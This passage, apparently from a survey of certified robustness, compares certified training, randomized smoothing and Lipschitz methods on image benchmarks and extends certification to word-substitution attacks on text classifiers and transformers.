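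Even a small box grows as it passes through many layers. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues limited this growth by dividing the network in two. Their method, TAPS, applies IBP to the whole ball through the early layers to get a range for every unit at the dividing line. It then attacks the later layers by searching within those ranges for the most damaging values. IBP makes the ranges too wide, while the attack may miss the worst point inside them, so the two errors partly cancel.

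TAPS runs a separate attack for each incorrect class and combines the results. A single attack on the overall loss can miss points where an incorrect class scores highest and end at one where two incorrect classes score fairly high but the correct class still scores higher.

Dividing the network makes the early layers hard to train. Adjusting them requires knowing how the loss would change if the ranges changed, but the attack finds its result by search, and no formula links that result to the ends of the ranges. COLT, an earlier method that also combined bounds with attacks, had no such link, so it could train only the layers after the dividing line. It had to move the line through the network in stages, and training a four-layer network took almost two days.

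Mao and colleagues supplied an artificial link, which they called a gradient connector. Suppose a unit's range runs from l to u and the attack chooses the value ẑ. Training multiplies the slope of the loss at ẑ by

max(0, 1 − 2(ẑ − l)/(u − l))

and treats the result as the slope for the lower end l. The upper end has a mirror-image formula. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and the attack chooses 0.1, the lower end receives 80% of the slope and the upper end none. If the attack chooses 0.5, neither end receives anything. Training thus adjusts whichever end of the range the attack came close to, and both parts of the network can learn together.

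Mao and colleagues compared the estimates with the exact worst-case loss on a small network. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. But training on the TAPS estimate alone produced networks that were hard to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, one such network withstood attacks on 94.5% of the pictures tested, but the verifier certified only 17.5%, and verification took an average of 14 minutes per picture. Mao and colleagues therefore multiplied the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. With the best weighting, certified accuracy was 93.62%, compared with 93.15% for IBP training alone, and verification took seven seconds per picture.

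STAPS combines the two ideas by sending SABR's small box, instead of the whole ball, through the early layers. In the original experiments on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it certified 22.16% of pictures, compared with 20.46% for SABR.

### Adding the two losses together

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, suspected that these constructions worked for a simpler reason, which was that they let a developer choose any point between adversarial training and IBP training. Their method MTL-IBP does this with a weighted sum:

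L = (1 − α) · (loss at the attack's point) + α · (IBP loss)

A small α can have a large effect because the IBP loss is often much larger than the attack's loss. If the attack's loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20, α = 0.01 gives a total of 0.695, and more than a quarter of that comes from the IBP term.

De Palma and colleagues also tried mixing the class scores (CC-IBP) and the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). After careful tuning, all three mixtures and SABR performed about equally well. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64, Exp-IBP raised the best certified accuracy at 1/255 from 9.54% to 13.30%.

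Fan and Li had already used the weighted sum as a baseline in 2021, with α = 0.5, in a training procedure that worked through the network in stages. Plain intervals certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 on their network. De Palma and colleagues used the same loss and α, and intervals certified 34.61%, about eight points more. They attributed the difference to the staged training and to Shi and colleagues' recipe for starting weights and penalties.

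SABR and TAPS rested on the idea that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss would train a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images. They approximated the worst-case loss by running a case-splitting verifier for 15 seconds per rival class, and compared it with the training loss at various values of α. The most accurate loss often did not produce the best network. At 2/255, the best results came from losses that overestimated the worst case. At 8/255, they came from losses below the verifier's figure, but that figure is an upper bound, so these losses may not have underestimated the true worst case.

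### Learning from a robust teacher

The newest methods add distillation. The network to be certified, the student, learns partly by imitating a second network, the teacher. The teacher has already gone through adversarial training and withstands attacks well, but it is nearly impossible to certify.

CC-DIST, which Alessandro De Palma published in 2026, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, the values the teacher computes just before it scores the classes. The method bounds how far the student's features can move within the ball and adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls those bounds towards the teacher's features.

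AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, imitates only the final class probabilities:

L = (1 − α) · D(teacher on x, student on x′) + α · (IBP loss)

Here x is the unaltered picture, x′ is the version that an attack on the student produced, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The student's output for the altered picture should therefore match the teacher's output for the original.

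Melis and colleagues think this gives the student a gentler target. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the correct score's lead grows, so training never stops pushing the scores apart. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's ideal gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 8, about 2.1. Once the gap reaches that size, the term stops widening it.

Imitation works only if the student trains on attacked pictures. In a test at a perturbation size of 2/255 with no IBP term, the teacher had an empirical robust accuracy of 72.41%. A student that copied the teacher only on unaltered pictures reached 30.72%, while one that trained on attacked pictures reached 73.62%.

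### Results from IBP to AD-CERT

These methods are hard to compare because each team used its own code and settings. *CTBENCH* (2024) introduced a library that implements many of them in the same way, and tuned the settings for each. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The figures for CC-DIST and AD-CERT come from their inventors, and the rest from the library's benchmark.

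| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever certified more | 49.96% / 35.25% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
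| CC-DIST | 55.13% / 35.52% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% / 35.84% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Both certified and clean accuracy rose from IBP to AD-CERT at the two smaller radii, certified accuracy by eight or nine points and clean accuracy by more than eleven.

At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by 0.56 points. When Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times at this radius with different random seeds, its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.90 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods between IBP and AD-CERT with much confidence. AD-CERT's small lead may be real, because its results varied much less, with a mean of 35.78% and a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

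Stronger verifiers account for much of the difference in results between the two radii. At radius 2/255, De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with a fast verifier and 63.24% with one that splits cases. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. The newer losses produce networks with more complicated behaviour that case splitting can still handle, but there is much less of this behaviour at the larger radius.

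### What better tuning changed

Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures can mislead, and a team may report the pair that favours its own method. Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP across the full range of trade-offs. For each method and test setting, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of training settings, including the learning rate, the training radius and the weights in the loss. It kept the networks that no other network beat on both measures. The search used fast verifiers, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the kept networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

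Kaulen and colleagues list two networks per method for comparison with earlier work. The next table shows the more strongly certified network of each pair.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 50.98% / 35.35% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 52.47% / 34.41% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 54.93% / 34.96% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
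| MTL-IBP | 54.18% / 35.27% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At 8/255, IBP, the 2018 method, certified as many pictures as its successors. All four methods contributed networks to the combined set of best trade-offs at this radius, and the differences were small. Another CROWN-IBP network reached 55.11% clean and 33.77% certified accuracy, compared with 46.29% and 33.38% in the original publications, so clean accuracy rose by almost nine points without a new method. On MNIST at radius 0.3, tuned IBP certified 94.00%, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%.

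The newer methods kept their lead at the smaller radii. Tuning did not bring IBP close to SABR or MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or on Tiny ImageNet. The search changed how the newer methods compared with each other. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR had trailed MTL-IBP by almost seven points in the library's benchmark, but after the search it trailed by less than two, with higher clean accuracy.

Some of the improvement came from undoing earlier simplifications. Shi and colleagues had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss, and most later work had followed them. In the search, IBP and CROWN-IBP did better with the gradual shift restored. The search also often selected a training radius larger than the one to be certified. The best settings depended on one another, which helps explain why people had missed them when tuning by hand.

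Kaulen and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet result conflicts with Melis and colleagues' claim to the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks. AD-CERT's 28.19% is higher than the 27.73% reported for MTL-IBP in the library's benchmark, but MTL-IBP reached 30.67% in the more thorough search, at almost the same clean accuracy. The higher figure better indicates what ReLU networks can do in this setting. It doesn't show that MTL-IBP is the better method, because Melis and colleagues did little tuning and AD-CERT might gain as much from an equally large search.

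All these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test pictures, which are meant to represent unseen pictures. De Palma and colleagues acknowledged doing this for the sake of comparison. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, choosing settings on a fifth of the training pictures instead. At 2/255, every set of trade-offs from the repeated search was worse than the one from tuning on the test pictures, and at 8/255 nearly all were. A search that trains each network only once also favours runs that did well by chance. Tuning on the test pictures inflates small differences most, which is another reason to discount the half-point gains at 8/255.

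The search also took a lot of computing time. Verifying the ten selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, an average of more than five days per network. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per picture to 100 reduced the total to 208 hours and left the set of best trade-offs almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more pictures.

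### Why the larger radius has stalled

Poor tuning made older methods look worse than they were, but it doesn't explain the plateau. The automatic search raised clean accuracy at 8/255 by several points for some methods but left the highest certified accuracy unchanged. Weak verification is not the main cause either, since a perfect verifier would add less than one point to AD-CERT's certified accuracy.

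The accuracy lost in making a network provable is a better explanation. A larger ball widens the intervals, and training has to give the bound more weight to limit this widening. Melis and colleagues set that weight, α, to 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Although teacher and student had the same layers, the student's clean accuracy was 9.5 points below its teacher's at the smaller radius and almost 20 points below at the larger. This loss also limits certified accuracy, however good the verifier is.

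But the accuracy lost in making networks provable explains only part of the shortfall. At 8/255, the teacher withstood attacks on 41.99% of pictures. If a student matched it and a verifier proved every one of those cases, certified accuracy would rise by about six points, and most pictures would still lack a certificate. To go further, researchers would first need a more robust network.

The network has hardly changed. Nearly all the results in the two tables come from CNN7, which has five convolutional layers and two linear ones and which Shi and colleagues used in 2021. Gowal and colleagues had recommended larger networks in 2018, but extra depth is a disadvantage for interval bounds.

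Kaulen and colleagues tried versions of CNN7 with half and twice as many filters, and related designs with five and nine layers. The wider network gave very good trade-offs, but some of the best results also came from the standard network and even the five-layer one. This suggests that doubling the width doesn't bring a large improvement. But they tested only at 2/255, and with a shorter time limit that may have favoured the smaller networks. The test is also weak evidence about 8/255 or networks many times larger. With extra training images, larger Lipschitz networks did reach somewhat higher certified accuracy, although their certificates use a different norm.

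The plateau near 36% is a limit of ReLU networks of about this size trained against interval bounds. The images and the radius don't set that limit, since SortNet had already reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 2022. Of the possible remedies, researchers have tested much larger networks the least.

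## How much has been guaranteed on full-size images

Interval training has been limited to small networks and small images. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-limited networks have produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, sometimes using networks with close to a billion parameters or more. These certificates are the field's most cited achievement. Their value depends on the share of photographs they cover, the size of the perturbations they guarantee against, and the computing they require.

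### Certified accuracy by radius

Cohen and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a standard classifier with about 26 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model with 552 million parameters in front of a classifier with 305 million. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest smoothing figures, using the same diffusion model with a classifier of 87 million parameters.

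Their improvement starts from the denoiser's mistakes. Any error in its estimate of the noise stays behind in the picture:

denoised picture = x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

Carlini and colleagues had adjusted their classifier to the artifacts that denoising typically leaves, while Hedayatnia and colleagues trained theirs on artifacts more likely to cause errors. For each training image, they drew random noise, changed it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result.

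The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by Euclidean radius, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Guarantee | Parameters | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | probabilistic | 26 million | – | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | probabilistic | 857 million | – | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
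| The same, trained on bad leftovers (2025) | probabilistic | 639 million | – | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |
| LiResNet (2023) | deterministic | 86 million | 35.0% (45.6%) | – | – | – | – |
| BRONet with generated pictures (2025) | deterministic | 86 million | 40.7% (52.3%) | – | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | deterministic | 2 billion | 41.2% (57.0%) | – | 22.4% (41.0%) | – | – |

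Smoothing is far ahead of LipNeXt. The 2022 diffusion method certifies 71% of photographs at radius 0.5. Those certificates also hold at 0.14, so it certifies at least 71% at the radius where LipNeXt certifies 41%. The diffusion method also keeps more clean accuracy than LipNeXt. Its classifier scores 88.6% without any defence, and about six points less when certifying at 0.5.

Larger Lipschitz networks do better, but slowly. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt at radius 1.0 on 400 of the 1,000 classes, and each doubling in size added just under two points of certified accuracy. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.0 and 0.9 at 0.14. The gap to smoothing at radius 1.0 is more than 30 points, so size alone is unlikely to close it. The number of classes matters too. The one-billion-parameter design certified 30.0% with 400 classes and 21.1%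 with all of them. (The LipNeXt paper does not state its picture size, but its training follows a later version of LiResNet's recipe.)

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so their 2025 smoothing figures have a margin of error of about nine points. Their 74% at radius 0.5 is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. At radius 3.0, their 29% is well above the 13.1% of the 2022 diffusion method, but an ensemble method from 2021 had already certified 23.4%.

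In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) certified 64.0% of 500 test photographs at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0 and 32.6% at 2.0. They trained a network to give similar internal features to two versions of the same photograph, with the same noise pattern at neighbouring strengths, and dissimilar features to different photographs. After further training with class labels, the network could classify a noisy photograph in a single run, without a separate denoiser.

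Lei and colleagues also repeated the 2022 diffusion method with a weaker classifier, which scores 81.35% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. With this classifier, the method certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0, 10 and 13 points below the original figures. A good part of the 2022 advance therefore probably came from a better classifier. This supports the original argument for smoothing, that certificates would improve as ordinary classifiers did.

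### What the radius allows an attacker to do

A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, and the square root of that number is about 388. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can spend it in several ways:

- Change one colour value by half its full range, about 127 of the 255 steps.
- Change about 16,000 values, 11% of the total, by one step each.
- Change every value by the same amount, about a third of a step. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small.

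Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by the full range, a distance of 1.73, so the certificates at 0.5 and 1.0 don't cover it. Brightening the whole photograph by 1% of the range moves it 3.9, more than any radius in the table. LiResNet's radius of 0.14 covers changing 1,296 colour values by one step each, less than 1% of the values in the photograph.

These balls therefore contain faint speckle and strong changes to a handful of values. They don't contain ordinary changes in lighting, a visible sticker or most small shifts and rotations. But they do contain attacks that work, and Carlini and colleagues note that undefended modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy at radius 0.5. A guarantee at that radius protects against changes that nobody can see and that would otherwise fool the network on almost every photograph.

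### Why high dimensions hurt under the maximum norm

Researchers who attack ImageNet classifiers more often use the maximum norm, usually with a limit of 4/255. A Euclidean radius R covers only R/√d in this norm, where d is the number of colour values, so certifying 4/255 on a full-size photograph requires an R of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so the noise level σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white. The smoothing results in the table used noise levels of at most 1.0.

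Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance, so another kind of noise might seem a better match for the maximum norm. Three groups proved in 2020 that changing the noise can't remove the problem:

- Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that, to certify a radius ε in the maximum norm, the noise on nearly every colour value must have a standard deviation at least proportional to ε√d.
- Greg Yang and colleagues showed that a method which uses only the vote can't reach useful certified accuracy beyond a radius of order 1/√d.
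- Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied noise drawn independently, from the same distribution, for every value. For norms ℓp with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which becomes 1/√d for the maximum norm. Gaussian noise already shrinks at this rate.

A simple base classifier shows where the square root comes from. Suppose it adds up all d = 150,528 colour values and answers "cat" if the total is below some threshold. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the total a standard deviation of σ√d, about 194. An attacker who raises every value by 1/255 raises the total by d/255, about 590, or three standard deviations, which is enough to overturn a 99.8% vote for "cat". Changing the shape of the noise makes little difference, because the sum of many independent values still follows a bell curve.

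No sensible image classifier works like this, but a certificate based only on votes must also hold for one that does. The theorems limit what such a certificate can prove, but they don't show that real smoothed networks are fragile.

They also limit the radius relative to the noise, and Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that large pictures may tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture of the same scene and divides the noise by four, so σ = 2 on the large picture does no more harm than σ = 0.5 on the small one. The Euclidean radius can then be four times larger too. Since √d is also four times larger, the guarantee for each colour value is the same at both resolutions.

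In practice, researchers have not raised the noise this way. Carlini and colleagues used the same three levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same Euclidean radius guarantees robustness to one-seventh as much change per colour value on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

Some later methods try to escape the theorems by dropping one of their assumptions. In 2022, Linyi Li and colleagues proposed double sampling, which also counts votes under a second noise distribution to get more information about the base classifier. They proved that the Euclidean radius can then grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss, provided that the base classifier is right on every noisy copy up to a certain distance, a strong condition for a real network on a difficult photograph. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* uses a first pass over the picture to decide which parts matter, then adds less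 noise to those parts in a second pass. Sun and colleagues object that this approach can't adjust the noise freely to each picture. Their own method can, and they report gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, though these radii are Euclidean.

Deterministic methods don't depend on votes, so the theorems don't apply to them. But their maximum-norm results have come from small images, including ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

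### The cost of certifying by sampling

Lei and colleagues timed several smoothing methods on one A800 graphics processor. The last column shows their time per photograph multiplied by 50,000, the number of photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is the standard test set.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per photograph | Time for the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 46 days |
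| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 134 days |
| DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes five votes per copy | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 5 years |
| Lei and colleagues' standard network | 10,000 | 6 s | 3.5 days |
| Lei and colleagues' deeper network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 58 days |

Hu and colleagues certified the whole validation set with LiResNet in less than a minute, and believed they were the first to calculate certified accuracy on all of it. Smoothing papers usually test 500 photographs, 1% of the set, though Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* still used 500 in 2025, with 10,000 copies of each.

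Using fewer copies loses little accuracy at moderate radii. When Lei and colleagues reduced the number from 100,000 to 10,000 for their standard network, certified accuracy fell by at most one point at every radius they reported. The largest radii are harder to certify with fewer copies. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 copies, a certificate at radius 3.0 requires at least 9,997 copies to agree.

Answering without a certificate is much faster. Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds to classify a photograph from 100 noisy copies and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An operator could rely on these faster answers and quote the certified accuracy from the test set, but could not check whether each incoming photograph had a certificate.

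Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing the chance requires exponentially more noisy copies of the image. They are wrong about the number of copies. If all the copies agree, cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the permitted chance of error. The time smoothing takes per photograph is a stronger objection to using it.

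Lin and colleagues tried to avoid most of the sampling. They replace the network's feature-detecting layers with a straight-line approximation around the picture, calculate how noise would spread through it, and sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This takes one run of the network instead of thousands, and they report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But they justify the approximation for small noise, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves a full-size photograph a distance of about 194. The samples also come from the approximation, so the confidence limit does not by itself cover the approximation's error, which makes the guarantee weaker than Cohen and colleagues'.

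### Certificates compared with attacks

The fairest comparison of certified and empirical robustness uses the same network design and norm. In 2019 Logan Engstrom and colleagues released a library that included a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a Euclidean radius of 3.0. The table compares its accuracy under their attack with the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50.

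| Radius | Ordinary network, under attack | Adversarially trained network, under attack | Smoothed network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 54% | 49% |
| 1.0 | below 1% | 51% | 37% |
| 2.0 | below 1% | 43% | 19% |
| 3.0 | below 1% | 35% | 12% |

At radius 0.5, the certified accuracy is five points lower than the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, a small loss in exchange for a proof. At radii 2.0 and 3.0, the gap is more than 20 points. Stronger attacks would probably lower the adversarially trained network's figures, so the true gap may be smaller.

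Part of it may also come from certificates that understate the radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked photographs that their smoothed network had classified correctly and certified. With perturbations of up to one and a half times the certified radius, the attack succeeded on 17% of the photographs, and with up to twice the radius, on 53%. The attack therefore failed on many photographs even well beyond the certified radius, though a better attack might have succeeded.

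Under the maximum norm, no certified result is directly comparable to the best empirical one. MeanSparse, a 2024 method from Sajjad Amini and colleagues, reached 62.12% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The closest certified figure is the 29% at a Euclidean radius of 3.0, which was measured on 100 photographs. That radius covers changes of just under 2/255 to every colour value, about half of what MeanSparse was tested against.

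Proofs now reach large image classifiers, as hoped, in one sense. In 2018 the best deterministic proof on ImageNet covered 6% of photographs shrunk to 64 × 64, and smoothing now covers most full-size photographs at radius 0.5. But model size was never the main obstacle for smoothing, which only requires running the network many times. Smoothing now certifies a larger share of images, but at the same small radii. Cohen and colleagues reported radii from 0.5 to 3.0 in 2019, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reported the same range in 2025.

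## Whether certificates carry over to text classifiers

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by a tiny amount, but can only replace a word in a text or leave it alone. Text classifiers can still be just as fragile as image classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A classifier correctly labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered".

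### Listing the allowed edits

Text has no natural distance to limit, so the threat model has to specify which edits an attacker may make. In the synonym threat model, the attacker may replace each word with any word from a fixed list of similar ones. In the edit-distance threat model, the attacker may make up to r word insertions, deletions or substitutions in total.

Even short lists of substitutes allow a huge number of sentences. If ten words in a sentence have five substitutes each, there are six choices per word and 6¹⁰ possible sentences, about 60 million. On IMDB, a standard test set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, Jia and colleagues' lists allowed a median of 10³¹ variants per review.

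They considered treating all synonyms as a single word, which would make substitutions harmless. But synonyms have synonyms of their own, and merging all the words linked this way put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Boxes around word vectors

A network reads each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Jia and colleagues took the smallest box containing the vectors of a word and all its substitutes, then passed the boxes through the network with interval bound propagation (IBP). If "good" is (0.5, 0.2), "great" is (0.9, 0.4) and "fine" is (0.3, 0.6), the box runs from 0.3 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. It also contains points that match no word, such as (0.9, 0.6), and these loosen the bound. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer to rearrange the vectors so that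 boxes would fit them more closely.

The table shows results for IMDB and for SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
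| SNLI | certified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

On IMDB, certified accuracy was less than a point below accuracy under attack, but clean accuracy fell by eight points. The certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds to compute, while the attack took over three hours. But the networks were small. The IMDB network ran one convolutional stage over the word vectors and averaged the results, and making it deeper or wider did not help it fit the training data.

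Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the number of substitutions instead. Boxes are too loose for this threat model because they let every word change at once. If each of 20 words can raise a unit's value by 0.1, the boxes allow a rise of 2, although three substitutions can raise it by only 0.3. To cover up to three substitutions, the team took every sentence with one substitution, tripled the resulting change in its vectors, and recorded the range of the first layer's outputs. This range covers any three substitutions because their combined effect on a linear layer equals the average of their three tripled effects. The team used ordinary IBP for the later layers.

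Their test sentences were short enough for a computer to try every permitted variant and find the true robust accuracy, which is rarely known in this field. The next table shows results for sentences from film reviews when an attacker may replace up to three letters, each with a letter from a neighbouring key.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
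| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The attack overstated the adversarially trained network's robustness by 49 points, which is unusually direct evidence for the original argument that testing isn't enough. Certified training had a much smaller advantage with synonyms, where there are far fewer variants. With up to three substitutions, true robust accuracy was 76.5% after certified training and 74.6% after adversarial training.

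### Why attention loosens the bounds

Most language classifiers are now transformers, such as Google's BERT. A transformer's attention layers compute three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies one word's query by another word's key to decide how much weight the second word gets, then adds up the values using those weights. Attention can therefore multiply two uncertain quantities together, whereas a linear layer multiplies an uncertain input by a fixed parameter. Every position also draws on every other, so changing one word makes the whole sentence uncertain after a single layer.

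Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built what they believed was the first verifier for these networks. To bound a product xy, they used the fact that (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) is never negative if lₓ and l_y are the lower limits of x and y. Multiplying this out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y

The right-hand side is linear, so it can pass through later layers like the bounds for a ReLU. But it may be far too low. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the bound is always 0, even at x = y = 1, where the product is 1.

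Shi and colleagues verified transformers with up to three layers. They let one word's vector move within a ball, so the certificate covers a synonym only if its vector lies inside that ball. On Yelp reviews, the average certified Euclidean radius fell from 0.48 with one layer to 0.15 with two and 0.07 with three. In the three-layer network, the nearest real word that changed the answer was about 1.1 away. With plain IBP, the three-layer radius was less than a billionth. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT because it was too hard to bound tightly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT.

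*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improved the bound by adding a second plane, based on the upper limits. In the example, this plane is x + y − 1, which is exact at x = y = 1 but too low at x = y = 0. Their verifier blends the two planes and adjusts the blend for each product, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes for each ReLU. On six-layer transformers, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's. It also handled TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers, compared with twelve in the standard small version of BERT. The tests still changed only one word at a time, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

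### Voting on altered copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so researchers randomly alter the text in other ways and take a majority vote of the network's predictions.

*SAFER* (2020) makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with random similar ones, and takes a vote of the classifier's predictions. Suppose "good" and "great" each have 50 equally likely replacements and share 40 of them. Swapping one for the other then affects at most 20% of the copies, so it can shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), the method works with any model, including those that split words into fragments. But the random replacements can damage the text. In the 2022 causal-intervention paper, which proposes a rival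 method, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The rival method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

RanMASK hides random words behind a blank marker, so it needs no list of synonyms. If a text has n words, the method keeps s of them and the attacker has changed d, the chance that a copy contains none of the changed words is

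C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. *CluCERT* (2025) uses the same count for language models. With 100 words, 10 kept and 5 changed, the chance is 58%. The attacker can therefore affect at most 42% of the copies, and a class that starts with more than 92% of the vote is sure to keep its majority. Hiding more words gives larger certificates but makes the text harder to classify. On AG News, a set of short news items, *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK was 96.2% accurate with 40% of words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. The number of word changes that at least half the texts could provably withstand rose from one to five.

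Masking leaves the length of the text unchanged, so it covers only substitutions. Deleting words covers insertions and deletions too, because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same copy. If each word has a probability p of deletion, and a class has a share v of the vote, then *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives its smallest possible share after r substitutions as

v − 1 + pʳ

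With p = 0.9 and v = 0.95, five substitutions leave at least 54% of the vote, but six might leave only 48%. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six substitutions at this rate, however long the text is, because 0.9⁷ is less than one half.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still make sense, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length. On IMDB, it deletes 90% of the words in a review of average length or shorter, and keeps about 23 words of a longer one. For a 1,000-word review, the rate is 97.7%, which raises the limit on certified substitutions from 6 to 29. The proof has to allow for an attacker changing the deletion rate by adding or removing words, so the program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to r edits. A variant,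 AdaptDel+, searches on the training set for how many words to keep in each range of lengths.

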